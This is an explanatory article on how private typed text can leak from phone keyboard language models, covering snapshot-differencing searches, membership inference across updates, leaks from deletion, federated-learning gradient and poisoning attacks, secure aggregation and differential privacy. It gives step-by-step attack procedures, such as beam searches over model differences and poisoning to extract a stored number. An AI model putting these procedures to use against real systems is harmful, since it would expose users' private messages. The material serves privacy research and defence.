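Someone who keeps every version of a keyboard model can compare two of them and look for phrases that became more probable. Ordinary phrases such as "see you tomorrow" are highly probable in both versions, so the comparison filters most of them out. The phrases that remain come mostly from training text the company added between versions. In one experiment, this comparison recovered a sentence that the same kind of search missed when it used only the newer model.

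Jagielski and colleagues illustrate the principle with averages. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of its 100 employees, $50,000, then hires one more person and publishes the new average, $50,300 (the figures are invented). Neither average alone reveals much about the new employee, but together they give the exact salary: 101 × $50,300 − 100 × $50,000 = $80,300. Nobody can subtract one language model from another this exactly, but a rougher version of the calculation works.

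Regular updates to phone keyboards let a person obtain successive versions of a language model. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues call each version a snapshot and a person with access to two versions a snapshot attacker. Their attacker can read every probability from both models but needs no knowledge of the training text.

### Scoring a phrase

The attacker goes through a phrase word by word. For each word, they take the probability that the new model gives it after the preceding words and subtract the probability from the old model. The sum of these changes is the differential score. For the relative form, they divide each change by the old probability before adding:

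differential score = sum of (new − old)

relative differential score = sum of (new − old) / old

Here is an invented example, in which someone's messages about a parent's illness entered the training text between two versions:

| Word | Old probability | New probability | Increase | Increase ÷ old probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dad | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| starts | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 60.0 |
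| chemo | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 14.0 |
| Monday | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 26.7 |
| **Total** | | | **2.20** | **105.7** |

Each word can add at most 1 to the ordinary score, so a four-word phrase can't score above 4. The attacker judges a phrase's score by its differential rank, which is the number of phrases of the same length that score higher. The most exposed phrase has a rank of zero.

The relative form gives more weight to words that had a low probability under the old model. Because training starts from random parameters, two models trained on identical text still differ slightly, and Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found the relative form more robust to this noise. But it can exaggerate tiny changes. A word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand adds 999 to the score, though the model would still almost never suggest it.

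### Finding phrases the attacker hasn't guessed

A 10,000-word vocabulary allows 10 quadrillion four-word phrases, far too many to score. The attacker instead uses a beam search, which builds phrases one word at a time and keeps only the most promising. With the settings that the researchers typically used, it works like this:

1. Score all 10,000 words as possible first words and keep them all.
2. Add every word in the vocabulary to each of them, which makes 100 million two-word phrases, and keep the 5,000 with the highest scores.
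3. Extend those 5,000 in the same way, which makes 50 million three-word phrases, and keep the best 2,500.
4. Extend those 2,500 and rank the resulting 25 million four-word phrases.

One query returns the probabilities of all 10,000 next words, so the whole search takes only about 17,500 queries to each model.

The search can miss a private phrase that begins with ordinary words. If the first two words hardly change in probability, the search discards them before it reaches the revealing part. The results also tend to share the same opening words, so the researchers sometimes divided the possible first words into groups and searched each group separately.

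### Planted sentences

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested the attack on models trained on three collections of text: about 900,000 words from the Penn Treebank (a standard research dataset), 20 million from Reddit comments, and 103 million from Wikipedia. They designed one of the Reddit models, which had 512 units and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, to resemble a phone's next-word predictor.

For each test, researchers trained one model on the original text and another from scratch on the same text plus several copies of a five-word canary, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices". In most tests, the search ranked the canary first without any hint about its wording.

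It could recover a canary even when the planted words made up only one in a million words of training text, which meant five copies in the Reddit data. At this frequency, a canary made of rare words scored 2.83 out of 5 in the phone-style model. Canaries that included common words scored only 0.23 to 0.74, because a few extra appearances hardly change the probability of a word the model has already seen thousands of times. With 50 copies, the scores ranged from 1.59 to 3.91.

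### Real messages

The same researchers then added real messages from online discussion groups to the Reddit data. After an update with messages about ice hockey, which made up about 1% of the training text, the top results included "National Hockey League champions" and "Minnesota North Stars playoff". An attacker who knew nothing about the update could have worked out its subject.

The results also contained many false leads. After an update with messages about Middle East politics, they included "Center for Policy Research", which appeared 93 times in the messages, often in email signatures. But they also included "Arab governments invaded Turkey", which appeared nowhere in the messages, and nonsense such as "Doll flies lay scattered". An attacker with only the list couldn't tell a quotation from a phrase the model had assembled from fragments.

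The search works better when an attacker can guess how a sentence begins. The researchers gave it the opening words of four phrases from the political messages. The table shows where each full phrase appeared in the results, depending on how many words the attacker knew.

| Phrase | Times in messages | 1 word known | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey searched an American plane | 6 | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 1st | – |
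| Israel allows freedom of religion | 3 | Not found | 789th | 56th | 1st | – |
| Iraq with an elected government | 2 | Not found | Not found | 5th | 1st | – |
| Israel sealed off the occupied lands | 2 | Not found | Not found | Not found | 3,443rd | 3rd |

The clearest evidence that the old version helps comes from the phrase "Turkey searched an American plane". Given only "Turkey", the search that used both models ranked the phrase second. An equivalent search of the new model alone didn't rank it in the top 10,000, and ranked it in the top 100 only when given "Turkey searched an". The other three phrases were much harder to recover, and the search could complete them only when given most of the words.

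Jagielski and colleagues object that such experiments can't distinguish a breach of privacy from a model adapting to a new subject. A model trained on hockey messages should give hockey phrases higher probabilities, whoever wrote them. This objection weakens the evidence from the lists of hockey phrases, but it applies less to the canaries and the sentence about the plane, because the attack recovered their exact wording.

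### Adding harmless text to the update

A company may not be able to hide a few private sentences by adding a large amount of harmless text to the same update. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested this by training the old model on only part of the Reddit data and saving the rest for the update. When they retrained the model from scratch, a canary planted 50 times scored 3.04 whether it was the only addition or the update also contained as much harmless text as the old model's entire training set. The harmless comments probably had little effect because few of them contained the words that led into the canary.

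Companies sometimes save time by continuing to train the old model on new text instead of retraining it from scratch. Continued training exposed the canary more, with scores between 3.25 and 3.56. Adding harmless text did help hide some of the real phrases here, but not predictably. "Troops surrounded village after", which appeared 12 times in the political messages, had a relative score of 174 when the researchers continued training on those messages alone. Its score fell to 8 when they added harmless text equal to 20% of the original data, but rose to 36 when they added as much harmless text as there was original data.

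### Public models trained on private text

An attacker can sometimes compare two versions of a model without having saved the old one. A company can download a public language model, train it further on its employees' email and use the result to complete their sentences. Any employee who can query the specialized model in full can compare it with the public one.

In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much the public model helps an attacker. They specialized three public models with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and tried to identify which texts had been used for training. Attacks that checked whether the specialized model predicted a text better than the public model did were consistently stronger than attacks that used the specialized model alone. The best attack on a version of Llama 2 trained on medical exam questions would rank a text from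 the training data above a similar text from outside it 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

LoRA therefore doesn't remove the risk, although it reduced memorization in other tests. Two of the four defences the researchers tried lowered the risk while keeping the model useful. These were dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and leaving certain layers unchanged.

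An attacker could learn what the private text was about without recovering any sentences from it. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run ordinary web text through a public model and its specialized version, then count which words are more likely in the second. When they tried this on a model trained on false facts about cake baking and computer code, the results included "cake", "culinary" and "script". The method still worked when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as specialized text. The researchers intended it for auditing models, but it could also reveal that a company's recent email was about layoffs or a merger.

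Someone who has the parameters of both models, and not only their probabilities, can learn more about the kind of text involved. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched public web pages for text that would move the original model's parameters toward those of the specialized model. A model trained on the pages they selected sorted news articles by subject with 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for randomly chosen pages and 88% for the real training data. The method finds public substitutes for the private text but doesn't recover the text itself. It also requires the parameters from which the specialized training began, so it wouldn't work on a keyboard model that its maker retrains from new random parameters.

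Gemini Nano 4 will have a related public model of this kind, Gemma 4. Comparing the two would put users' messages at risk only if Google used such messages to adapt Gemini Nano 4.

### When deleting someone's text exposes it

European law gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data. To honor such a request fully, a company may have to retrain its model without that person's messages and send the new version to users. An attacker who kept the old version then has one model trained with those messages and one trained without them, and can compare the two models' probabilities to find phrases that became less probable.

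Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed that comparing the old and new models can reveal deleted text even when the company retrains the model without it, the most thorough form of deletion. Their attack starts with the new model's probabilities and moves them toward the old model's and beyond, which exaggerates the difference between the two. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.10 in the new model and 0.20 in the old one. The old probability is twice the new one, so at one typical setting the attack doubles 0.10 twice, which gives 0.40 before rescaling. The word may then overtake others that were more likely in both models. To avoid nonsense, the attack ignores words that were extremely unlikely in the old model.

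The researchers trained two language models on news articles, then retrained them without some of the articles. They gave the attack the first half of each deleted passage and counted how often it reproduced the rest in full. Using both the old and new versions of Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, the attack succeeded for 22% of the passages, compared with 10% using the old version alone and 0.4% using the new version alone. With the larger Llama 2, which had memorized more to begin with, it succeeded for 44% using both versions, compared with 38% using the old version alone.

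The researchers also tried the attack on 1,000 invented patient records, of which they deleted 100. An attacker who knew details such as a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit could recover 21% of the deleted records in full by using both models, compared with 14% using only the old model and none using only the new one. Adding unrelated text during the retraining offered little protection, even at ten times the amount of deleted text.

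Deletion therefore protects a person from anyone who has only the new version, but increases the risk from someone who has both. Some researchers rule out the possibility of comparing versions. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026), for example, assumes that the company takes the old model offline immediately, but that assumption fails for a model already copied to phones. Deleting the text may still be worthwhile, because otherwise it could remain in every future version, but a company that receives a deletion request after release can no longer offer complete erasure.

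Deletion can also affect people who didn't ask for it. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed 5% of the training data from image classification models, then tried to identify which other images were still in the training set. The models' predictions stayed fairly stable for those images and changed more for images that had never been in the set. On one set of pictures, using the models from both before and after the deletion raised the attack's accuracy from 82–86% to 91–94%. These models were badly overfitted, so the attack would probably be less accurate against a well-trained keyboard model.

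An attacker might request deletions to expose other people's data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that for certain tasks, someone who controls very few of the data points can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by asking the operator to delete those points. The proof doesn't show that the attack would work on a language model. The paper also proposes a stricter definition of safe deletion that protects the people whose data remains.

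### Finding out whether and when someone's text was used

Attackers may already have a text and want to know whether a company trained a model on it. Trying to find out is called membership inference. If a model was trained only on messages from a clinic's patients, for example, showing that someone's message was in the training data would reveal that the person was a patient.

Jagielski and colleagues set up the problem as a game. A company trains a model, then updates it one or more times with new batches of data. A referee picks one of the updates at random and flips a coin to decide whether to show the attacker an example from that update's batch or a similar example that the company never used. The attacker can query every version and must guess whether the company used the example and, if so, in which update.

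The attack measures each model version's error on an example, then subtracts or divides the two results. Suppose the error falls from 3.0 to 1.2 after an update (invented figures), a difference of 1.8 and a ratio of 0.4. If the error on similar unused examples usually falls only to 2.8, the company probably trained on this one. The attacker can train and update a substitute model on similar data to find a suitable cutoff and to choose between subtraction and division, since neither was always better.

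The researchers tested the attack on pictures of clothing, pictures of animals and vehicles, shopping records and film reviews. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the clothing pictures, with an update of ten images, access to the old model raised the attack's accuracy from 52% to 79%. The advantage shrank as updates grew, and accuracy fell to 70% with 320 images. For film reviews, the only text in the study, the attack was 63% accurate after a small update, while attacks on the new model alone did no better than guessing.

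Those figures are averages, and an attacker who flags only the examples they are confident about can be right much more often. In one test, where the new pictures differed sharply from the old ones, 98% of the examples that the attack flagged really were in the update. The attack found only about a fifth of the examples in the update, but that doesn't help the people whose data it did find. The new text in a keyboard update probably differs from the old text too, though usually less sharply.

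More versions also help an attacker work out when the company used an example in training. In a test with the animal and vehicle pictures, the attack correctly identified whether a picture was used, and when, 51% of the time after two updates, compared with 25% for guessing. After eight updates, its accuracy fell to 38%, but guessing would have been right only 6% of the time. The timing itself can be sensitive. If a phrase about an illness first appears in the March version of a keyboard model, someone probably began typing it shortly before.

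This was a small part of the 2022 study, and other researchers have since developed it. Fu and Hong (2026), in *Timing is Everything*, trained a neural network to recognize how a model's answers change across successive updates. They report that, in tests on three language models and three image models, it was much better than earlier methods at predicting when a company had used an example. The three defences they tested involved a trade-off between privacy and the model's usefulness.

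### Showing fewer words, or training again before release

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tried two inexpensive defences, as well as differential privacy, which stopped their search but cut the model's accuracy roughly in half.

One defense was to return only the new model's most probable next words. The fewer words the attacker could see, the less the recovered phrases resembled the private text. Jagielski and colleagues give a further reason to expect this limit to help, having proved that, under realistic assumptions, an attacker who learns only whether each model's top answer is correct gains nothing from having the old version.

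An ordinary app can't enforce the limit on a phone, so Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues suggest running the model in secure hardware, which few app developers can currently do. Other keyboard functions, such as interpreting swipes, would probably have to move there too if they depend on the hidden probabilities. The limit also wouldn't hide a phrase the model had learned strongly. In the invented example above, "starts" has a probability of 0.61 after "Dad", so the keyboard would show it as the top suggestion.

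The other defence was to train the model in two stages and release only the final version. The researchers first continued training an existing model on text that contained a canary, then on other text without it. The second stage reduced the canary's score from 3.27 to 0.26.

This would be easier to use for a phone keyboard, because the company does all the work before release and doesn't have to control the phone. But the text in the last stage has to be harmless, or the company exposes a different group of people instead. The extra training could also make the model forget some of the new words the update was meant to teach it, and the researchers don't report how it affected accuracy. They tested the method on only one type of canary. A low score doesn't prove that the private text is gone, either. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) warns that a model may retain information that an attacker can't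 currently extract, and that later updates can change what is recoverable.

### How closely the experiments match a real keyboard

The main experiments used models of about the right size for a phone. The phone-style model that leaked "Turkey searched an American plane" was slightly smaller than Gboard's, whereas many attacks on language models work best on very large ones. It is also realistic to assume that an attacker who copies a model from a phone can read all the probabilities it produces.

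The updates were much less realistic. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues only added one batch of text, whereas a real update may also remove old text and mix new messages from a huge number of people. The discussion groups also covered subjects that were uncommon in the original data, which made their phrases stand out, but most private messages are about the same everyday subjects as everyone else's.

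The amount of training text matters too. In the Reddit data, five copies of a sentence were enough to make up one word in a million. In a training set of 10 billion words, it would take 2,000 copies, far more than most people would ever type.

Neither Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues nor Jagielski and colleagues used federated learning. It greatly reduced memorization in Thakkar and colleagues' tests of single models, and it would probably also reduce what an attacker learns by comparing two models. The reduction might not be enough, because the old version helps an attacker detect changes too small to notice in the new version alone.

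No one appears to have published an attempt to compare successive Gboard models in this way. Anyone who saved the files from earlier versions of the app could try it, and could add new versions as Google releases them.

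## What can leak while the model is still being trained?

The operator of a federated learning system can use the update that a person's phone sends back to work out which words they typed, and can often reconstruct whole sentences. Cryptography can hide individual updates from a server that follows the rules, but a dishonest operator could get around it. People whose phones take part in training can also see unfinished versions of the model. In experiments, participants have used these versions to recover each other's text, though the experiments had far fewer participants than a phone keyboard has.

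### What a participating phone can work out

In the original form of federated learning, an attacker who takes part in training can subtract one version of the model from the next to get the average of everyone's updates, then remove their own. Suppose four participants train a model and one parameter changes by an average of 5, while the attacker's own update was 2. The four updates add up to 20, so the other three add up to 18, an average of 6. The attacker can repeat this for every parameter.

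A single Gboard user would have difficulty doing this. A phone receives the model only in the rounds it joins, so it would rarely get two consecutive versions. The average would also cover thousands of other phones. Someone who controlled many phones could collect more versions.

*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) showed that the difference between versions of a model can reveal which words other participants used. Many language models have a table with one row of numbers for each word, and training changes only the rows for words that occur in the text.

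The team split a set of health-care reviews between an attacker and one other participant, who together trained a model to predict star ratings. The attacker guessed that the other participant had trained on a review if all its words appeared in the same batch of text. This method identified every review that the other participant had trained on. With batches of 32 reviews, 92% of the reviews it flagged were in the training data, but with batches of 512 this fell to 62%, because a large batch contains most common words. The attacker could also tell which kind of doctor the reviews described, from words such as "pregnancy" and "ultrasound". On another set of reviews, the attacker could identify many of the writers even when 30 participants trained together.

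This method wouldn't work directly on Gboard's model, which uses the same table to read words and to score possible next words. Scoring changes every row slightly, so a change in a word's row doesn't show that someone used that word.

### Attacks that provoke a response

A participant can also manipulate the training to learn more about other people's data. In *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017), the attacker trains a second network to generate pictures that the shared model assigns to another person's category, such as photos of Alice. The attacker then labels these fakes as someone else, "Eve", and trains the shared model on them. When Alice's device trains the shared model on her real photos, the model gets better at distinguishing them from the fakes, which gives the attacker finer details to copy.

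Melis and colleagues object that this attack doesn't recover any training picture. The fakes resemble the real photos only because all photos of Alice look alike. The attack also assumes that one participant holds all the data in a category, and they knew of no real system where that is the case. It isn't the case for a keyboard model, because its categories are words that everybody types.

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, used a similar provocation for membership inference. The attacker makes the shared model worse at recognizing a particular picture. In the next round of training, the error on that picture falls sharply if another participant has it, and less if nobody does. The table shows how often different attackers were right about whether a picture was in the training data, when random guessing would be right half the time.

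| Attacker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participant who only observes | 72.2% |
| Participant who interferes | 76.7% |
| Server that only observes | 79.2% |
| Server that interferes | 82.1% |
| Server that interferes and isolates one participant | 87.3% |

The server did better because it received each participant's updates separately. The participant's advantage over an outsider is less clear. In a separate test on a finished model of the same type, an attacker who had the parameters was right 74.3% of the time, slightly more often than the participant who only observed.

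### When a few organizations train a large model

More recent studies look at hospitals, courts or companies that jointly adapt a large language model. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) divided emails from Enron among four participants, who adapted models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. Each participant used each of its emails only once. They then gave the shared model the first 80% of an email and asked for the rest. In the last ten of 60 rounds, the largest model completed 2.0% of the emails almost perfectly, compared with 1.0% for the smallest.

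Leakage increased when an attacker compared the models from consecutive training rounds and favored words whose probability had just risen. The paper puts this increase at 13.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model in its results section, but at 21.4% in its introduction. Adding noise during training reduced the leakage but made the models less accurate.

In the attack by Hu and colleagues, one participant extracted another's personal details. That group was also small, with five participants training the model on Chinese legal records.

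Participants can now recover exact sentences from a combined update, as Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*. Their attack runs as follows:

1. Subtract the attacker's own contribution from the combined update.
2. Work out which words the other participants probably used.
3. Build candidate sentences from those words, using the model to judge which are plausible.
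4. Keep a candidate only if the changes it would have caused during training are present in the update.
5. Subtract the changes caused by the recovered sentences and search the remainder again.

In one test, four participants had 32 short film reviews each. The attack's first pass recovered 51 of the 128 reviews, and repeated passes that subtracted what had already been found raised the total to 100. All of these were correct, but with longer text, emails of up to 96 words or word fragments, only two thirds of the results were correct.

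The attack recovers less as the combined update covers more text. Its best results came from updates that covered up to four times as many tokens (words or word fragments) as there are numbers in the model's representation of each token. If 6,500 phones each trained on 100 words, one update to Gboard's model would cover 650,000 words, almost a thousand times the 670 numbers in the model's running state. The attack is also fully effective on only one family of model designs, which doesn't include Gboard's LSTM. Random noise stopped all exact recovery at every level tested, but capping the size of the updates had no effect.

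### Poisoned contributions

A malicious participant can make someone else's secret easier to extract without seeing it. Suppose an honest participant's data contains "SSN number for Alice is" followed by the number. The attacker knows the wording but not the number, and trains a copy of the model to give many random numbers a low probability after those words. The honest participant's training raises the probability of the right number. Together, these changes make the right number more likely relative to the wrong ones, so the attacker can get it by querying the shared model.

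In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026), one of ten participants used a poisoning attack to target 100 secrets held by the others. Without the attack, the models gave at most 7 of the secrets a probability above one half. With it, they did so for 83 to 100, depending on the model. The poisoned models scored about as well as before on standard tests, so their operator might not notice the attack.

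A phone keyboard would be a much harder target. If the server weights participants equally, each of 6,500 phones has 1/650 as much influence as each of ten participants, although someone with many phones could regain some of that influence. The experiment's participants also trained on their data ten times in each of 80 rounds, which encourages memorization. Gboard's small dictionary also excludes most long numbers.

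Al Mamun and colleagues claim that a variant of their attack works despite differential privacy, but their results give little support for this. In the variant, the attacker takes a list of candidate numbers and measures how much the model's error rises when each one is slightly altered. The rise should be steepest around the true number. The researchers tried this on one secret in a small model trained centrally with different amounts of noise. The true number came first only when they added so little noise that the model had no meaningful privacy guarantee (they listed epsilon, which measures the guarantee's strength, as infinite). At an epsilon of 10, the true number scored below the average wrong candidate.

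### Reading the words in one phone's update

A server that receives each phone's update separately can passively compare the model it sent with the version that comes back. Any difference comes from that phone's text, and Suliman and Leith showed that the words are easy to recover from it.

Gboard's model has an adjustable number for each of its 9,502 dictionary entries, called an output bias. The model adds the bias to a word's score before it turns the scores into probabilities, so raising the bias makes the word more likely everywhere. Training calculates a gradient for each bias, which shows how the error would change if the bias rose, and moves the bias in the opposite direction:

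gradient = total probability the model gave the word − number of times the person typed it

change in bias = −(learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate sets the size of each step, and was 0.001 in these experiments. A word's total probability is the sum of the probabilities the model gave it at each position in the text. For a word the person never typed, the gradient can't be negative, because there is nothing to subtract from the total probability. For a typed word it is almost always negative, because the model rarely gives any particular word a high probability.

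The researchers trained the model on one sentence, "learning online is not so private". Six biases differed in sign from the other 9,496, and they belonged to the six words in the sentence. The table compares "online" with "the", which isn't in the sentence. The figures for "online" fit the published result, and those for "the" are invented.

| Word | Times typed | Total probability | Gradient | Change in bias |
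|---|---|---|---|---|
| online | 1 | 0.006 | −0.994 | +0.000994 |
| the | 0 | 0.300 | +0.300 | −0.000300 |

Suliman and Leith list the changes for the six typed words as negative numbers, under a heading that means the new value minus the old. Those differences should be positive under the ordinary training procedure they describe, as in the table above. Their figures match the old value minus the new, which is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate. This doesn't affect the attack, since the changes for the typed words still have the opposite sign from the rest.

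### Recovering the word order

The list of words can already be sensitive, but the server can also use the returned model to put them in order:

1. Choose one of the recovered words as the start of a sentence.
2. Ask the returned model for the most likely next word, ignoring any word that isn't on the list.
3. Repeat until the sentence is complete, then start again with another word from the list.
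4. Rank the resulting sentences by how much better the returned model predicts them than the original did.

The ranking is necessary because this method produces one sentence for every recovered word, far more sentences than the person typed. The ranking uses log-perplexity, which adds up the model's errors on each word of a sentence. If the total falls from 20 in the original model to 8 in the returned one (invented figures), a 60% drop, the phone probably trained on that sentence. The total for a common phrase might fall only from 9 to 8, or 11%, because the original model already predicted it well.

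Suliman and Leith tested both steps on their copy of the real Gboard model. They simulated phones holding 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 four-word text messages from an American English collection. Word recovery remained accurate regardless of the number of messages, the length of training or whether the phone processed the messages in small batches. The main limit was the model's small dictionary.

Sentence recovery depended more on the training, and improved as the number of passes through the messages rose from 50 to 100 to 1,000, probably far more than a real phone would make. But the server could sometimes reconstruct sentences well after a single pass by multiplying the difference between the two models, which imitates a larger training step.

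### Adding noise on the phone

A phone could hide its owner's words by adding random noise to the update before sending it. Suliman and Leith tried this in two ways.

In one experiment, the phone added noise at every training step. The noise gave some unused words the same sign as the typed ones, and in a test with 256 messages the attack returned about 600 words, only about half of them real. But the real words had changed more than the false ones, so the researchers could remove most of the false words by ignoring small changes. With this filter, they recovered almost as many words as without noise, even when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The phone multiplied this noise by the learning rate of 0.001, so the amount added to the model at each step was much smaller.

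In the other, the phone added noise once, to the finished update, which protected the words better. Noise of 0.01 or more sharply reduced word recovery even after many training passes. After a single pass, when the changes are smaller, the attack worked well only with noise of up to about 0.0001. Noise of 0.1 also ruined the reconstructed sentences, but it made the model useless.

Suliman and Leith conclude that adding noise on the phone is ineffective. More precisely, their results show that small amounts don't prevent leakage and large amounts reduce accuracy too much. They didn't choose the amounts to meet a formal privacy guarantee, so the experiment doesn't show that such a guarantee would fail. The approach is difficult mainly because each phone has to add enough noise to hide its entire update by itself.

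### How secure aggregation hides an update

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of many updates without seeing any single one. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, called a mask. One phone adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

Suppose three phones are training a model with one parameter. Phones A and B agree on the mask 31, A and C on 12, and B and C on 50.

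| Phone | True update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +31 +12 | 48 |
| B | −2 | −31 +50 | 17 |
| C | 4 | −12 −50 | −58 |
| **Sum** | **7** | **0** | **7** |

The server receives 48, 17 and −58, which reveal only that the updates add up to 7. Real systems make the numbers wrap around within a fixed range, like the hours on a clock, so that a masked number reveals nothing about the true one. Some phones will lose their connection partway through, so phones also share the information needed to remove a missing phone's masks.

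This also makes noise added on the phone more useful. If 6,500 phones each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 81. The server sees only the sum, so everyone's noise protects each person. Google used this combination to train the feature that selects text on Android phones, as Daly and colleagues report in *Federated Learning in Practice*. The noise was still too small for a meaningful formal privacy guarantee, so Google tested the model for memorization with canaries instead.

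Google researchers proposed secure aggregation in 2016, but when Suliman and Leith published their attack in 2022, they knew of no real product that used it. In 2023, Google reported that it had trained two Gboard models with secure aggregation.

### What users still have to trust

Even the sum of many phones' updates can reveal typed words. *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning* (Suliman, Leith and Halimi) describes a server applying the same sign test to the combined update from many simulated phones. When the model had output biases, as Gboard's does, adding more phones didn't reduce the share of typed words the server recovered. Without the biases, adding phones did reduce that share, so removing the biases would be a simple way to improve privacy. Even with the biases, a list of words from thousands of phones would include much of the dictionary and wouldn't show who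 typed what.

The more serious objection is that the operator runs most of the system meant to restrain it. Phones need each other's cryptographic keys to agree on masks, and Google's servers supply those keys. Suliman and Leith point out that a dishonest operator could invent the other phones, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. In the example above, if the operator secretly controlled B and C, it would know their updates were −2 and 4 and could subtract them from 7 to find that A's update was 5.

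A dishonest server can also attack a group in which every phone is real. Suliman and Leith describe work by Dario Pasquini and colleagues in which the server sends different models to different phones. For example, the server could send B and C models altered to produce updates of zero. The sum would then equal A's update, even though every phone had followed the protocol.

Noise added on the phones doesn't fully solve this because fake phones can leave out their share of the noise, as Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) explain in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*. If 6,499 of the 6,500 phones in the earlier example were fake, the real one would be protected only by its own noise, with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 81.

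Suliman and colleagues also examined the messages that Gboard sent from a Pixel phone. Some of the training records included a device identifier, so Google could tell which phones had taken part. Google's server could also use a device's identity to choose its training group, and some training-related responses went to the server without aggregation. These findings don't show that Google has singled anyone out.

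They therefore question whether federated learning offers much more privacy than sending the text to a server that promises to use it for training and delete it immediately, since both require users to trust the operator. They concede that a reputable company with strong oversight may deserve this trust.

Daly and colleagues at Google accept part of the criticism. They describe secure aggregation as protection against an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but may study everything it receives. They call the defense against fake phones an open problem.

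Even so, secure aggregation protects users better than a promise to delete their text. If a server has followed the protocol, nobody can later recover individual updates from its records, including hackers, curious employees and governments with court orders. A dishonest operator would have to plan the attack in advance and change how the system runs. That makes an attack harder, but users can't easily check whether the operator has made such a change.

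Secure aggregation also does nothing to limit how much of one person's typing ends up in the finished model.

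## How does differential privacy limit what a released model can reveal?

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much one person's text can change a trained model, so the protection lasts even after an attacker has copied the model. For a phone keyboard, engineers cap the size of each phone's contribution and add random noise to the combined result. The noise reduces accuracy somewhat, but the loss can be small when thousands of phones contribute to each training round. The protection weakens each time a company trains on the same person's text, so engineers also limit how often a phone can take part.

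### Epsilon, delta and rho

Because of the random noise, training twice on the same data gives two slightly different models. DP compares the chances of each possible result with and without one person's data. Call the full training data D, the same data without that person D′, and the training procedure M. The procedure satisfies (epsilon, delta)-DP if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

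Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^epsilon × Pr[M(D′) in S] + delta

and the same is true with D and D′ swapped.

Suppose someone has typed "Dad starts chemo Monday". Training without their data might have a 2% chance of producing a model in which an attacker's search finds that phrase. If epsilon is 1, including their data can multiply that chance by at most e^epsilon, or about 2.7, which raises it to at most about 5.4%, plus delta. Delta allows for very rare results that break the limit, and Google sets it at 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows.

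Google also states its guarantees as zero-concentrated DP (zCDP), a definition from Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*. It uses a quantity called the privacy loss, which is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier a result is with the person's data than without it. A result that is 2.7 times as likely has a privacy loss of 1. zCDP uses a single number, rho, to limit how often large losses can occur:

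D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ rho × α, for every α greater than 1

Here D_α is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A higher α gives more weight to the results with the largest privacy losses. Under this limit, the privacy loss behaves roughly like a bell curve with mean rho and variance 2·rho.

Bun and Steinke show that the chance of a loss greater than rho + λ is at most e^(−λ²/(4 × rho)). Setting that chance equal to delta and solving for λ gives a simple conversion:

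epsilon = rho + 2 × √(rho × ln(1/delta))

A simple formula for converting rho to epsilon is rho + 2√(rho × ln(1/delta)). For a rho of 0.89 and a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, it gives 0.89 + 2√(0.89 × 23.03), or about 9.94. Xu and colleagues report an epsilon of 9.01 for Gboard models with the same rho and delta. Their method is tighter because it uses the whole distribution of the privacy loss, while the simple formula uses a rough limit on the largest losses. An epsilon of 9.01 allows a factor of about 8,200, although the average privacy loss at this rho is at most 0.89, a factor of about 2.4.

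### Protecting a person, not a sentence

Early work on DP in machine learning mostly protected single training examples. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) explains that this isn't enough for a keyboard, because one person may contribute thousands of examples and type the same sensitive phrase many times. If someone types their new address 50 times, sentence-level DP hides the effect of any one copy, but the model can still learn the address from the other 49.

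Sentence-level DP gives some protection to a group of sentences, but that protection weakens quickly as the group grows. Bun and Steinke prove that a guarantee of rho for one item becomes k² × rho for k items. If each sentence has a rho of 0.01, a person who types 1,000 sentences has a rho of 10,000, which is practically no protection.

User-level DP avoids this problem by comparing the full data with the same data without anything one person contributed. This suits federated learning well because each phone already condenses all its text into one update. In Google's version, the comparison replaces all of one device's updates with zeros.

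Someone whose phone and tablet both help train the model counts as a group of two. If rho is 0.89 for each device, it is 3.56 for the person, and the simple conversion gives an epsilon of 9.94 for each device and 21.7 for the person.

### One round of DP-FedAvg

McMahan and colleagues' 2017 method, DP-FedAvg, adds user-level DP to federated averaging. A round works like this:

1. The server picks phones at random, giving each the same small chance.
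2. Each phone trains on its own text and calculates its update.
3. If the update's length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) exceeds a limit, the phone scales it down to that limit. This is called clipping.
4. The server adds up the clipped updates and adds random noise.
5. The server divides the result by the expected number of phones and applies it to the model.
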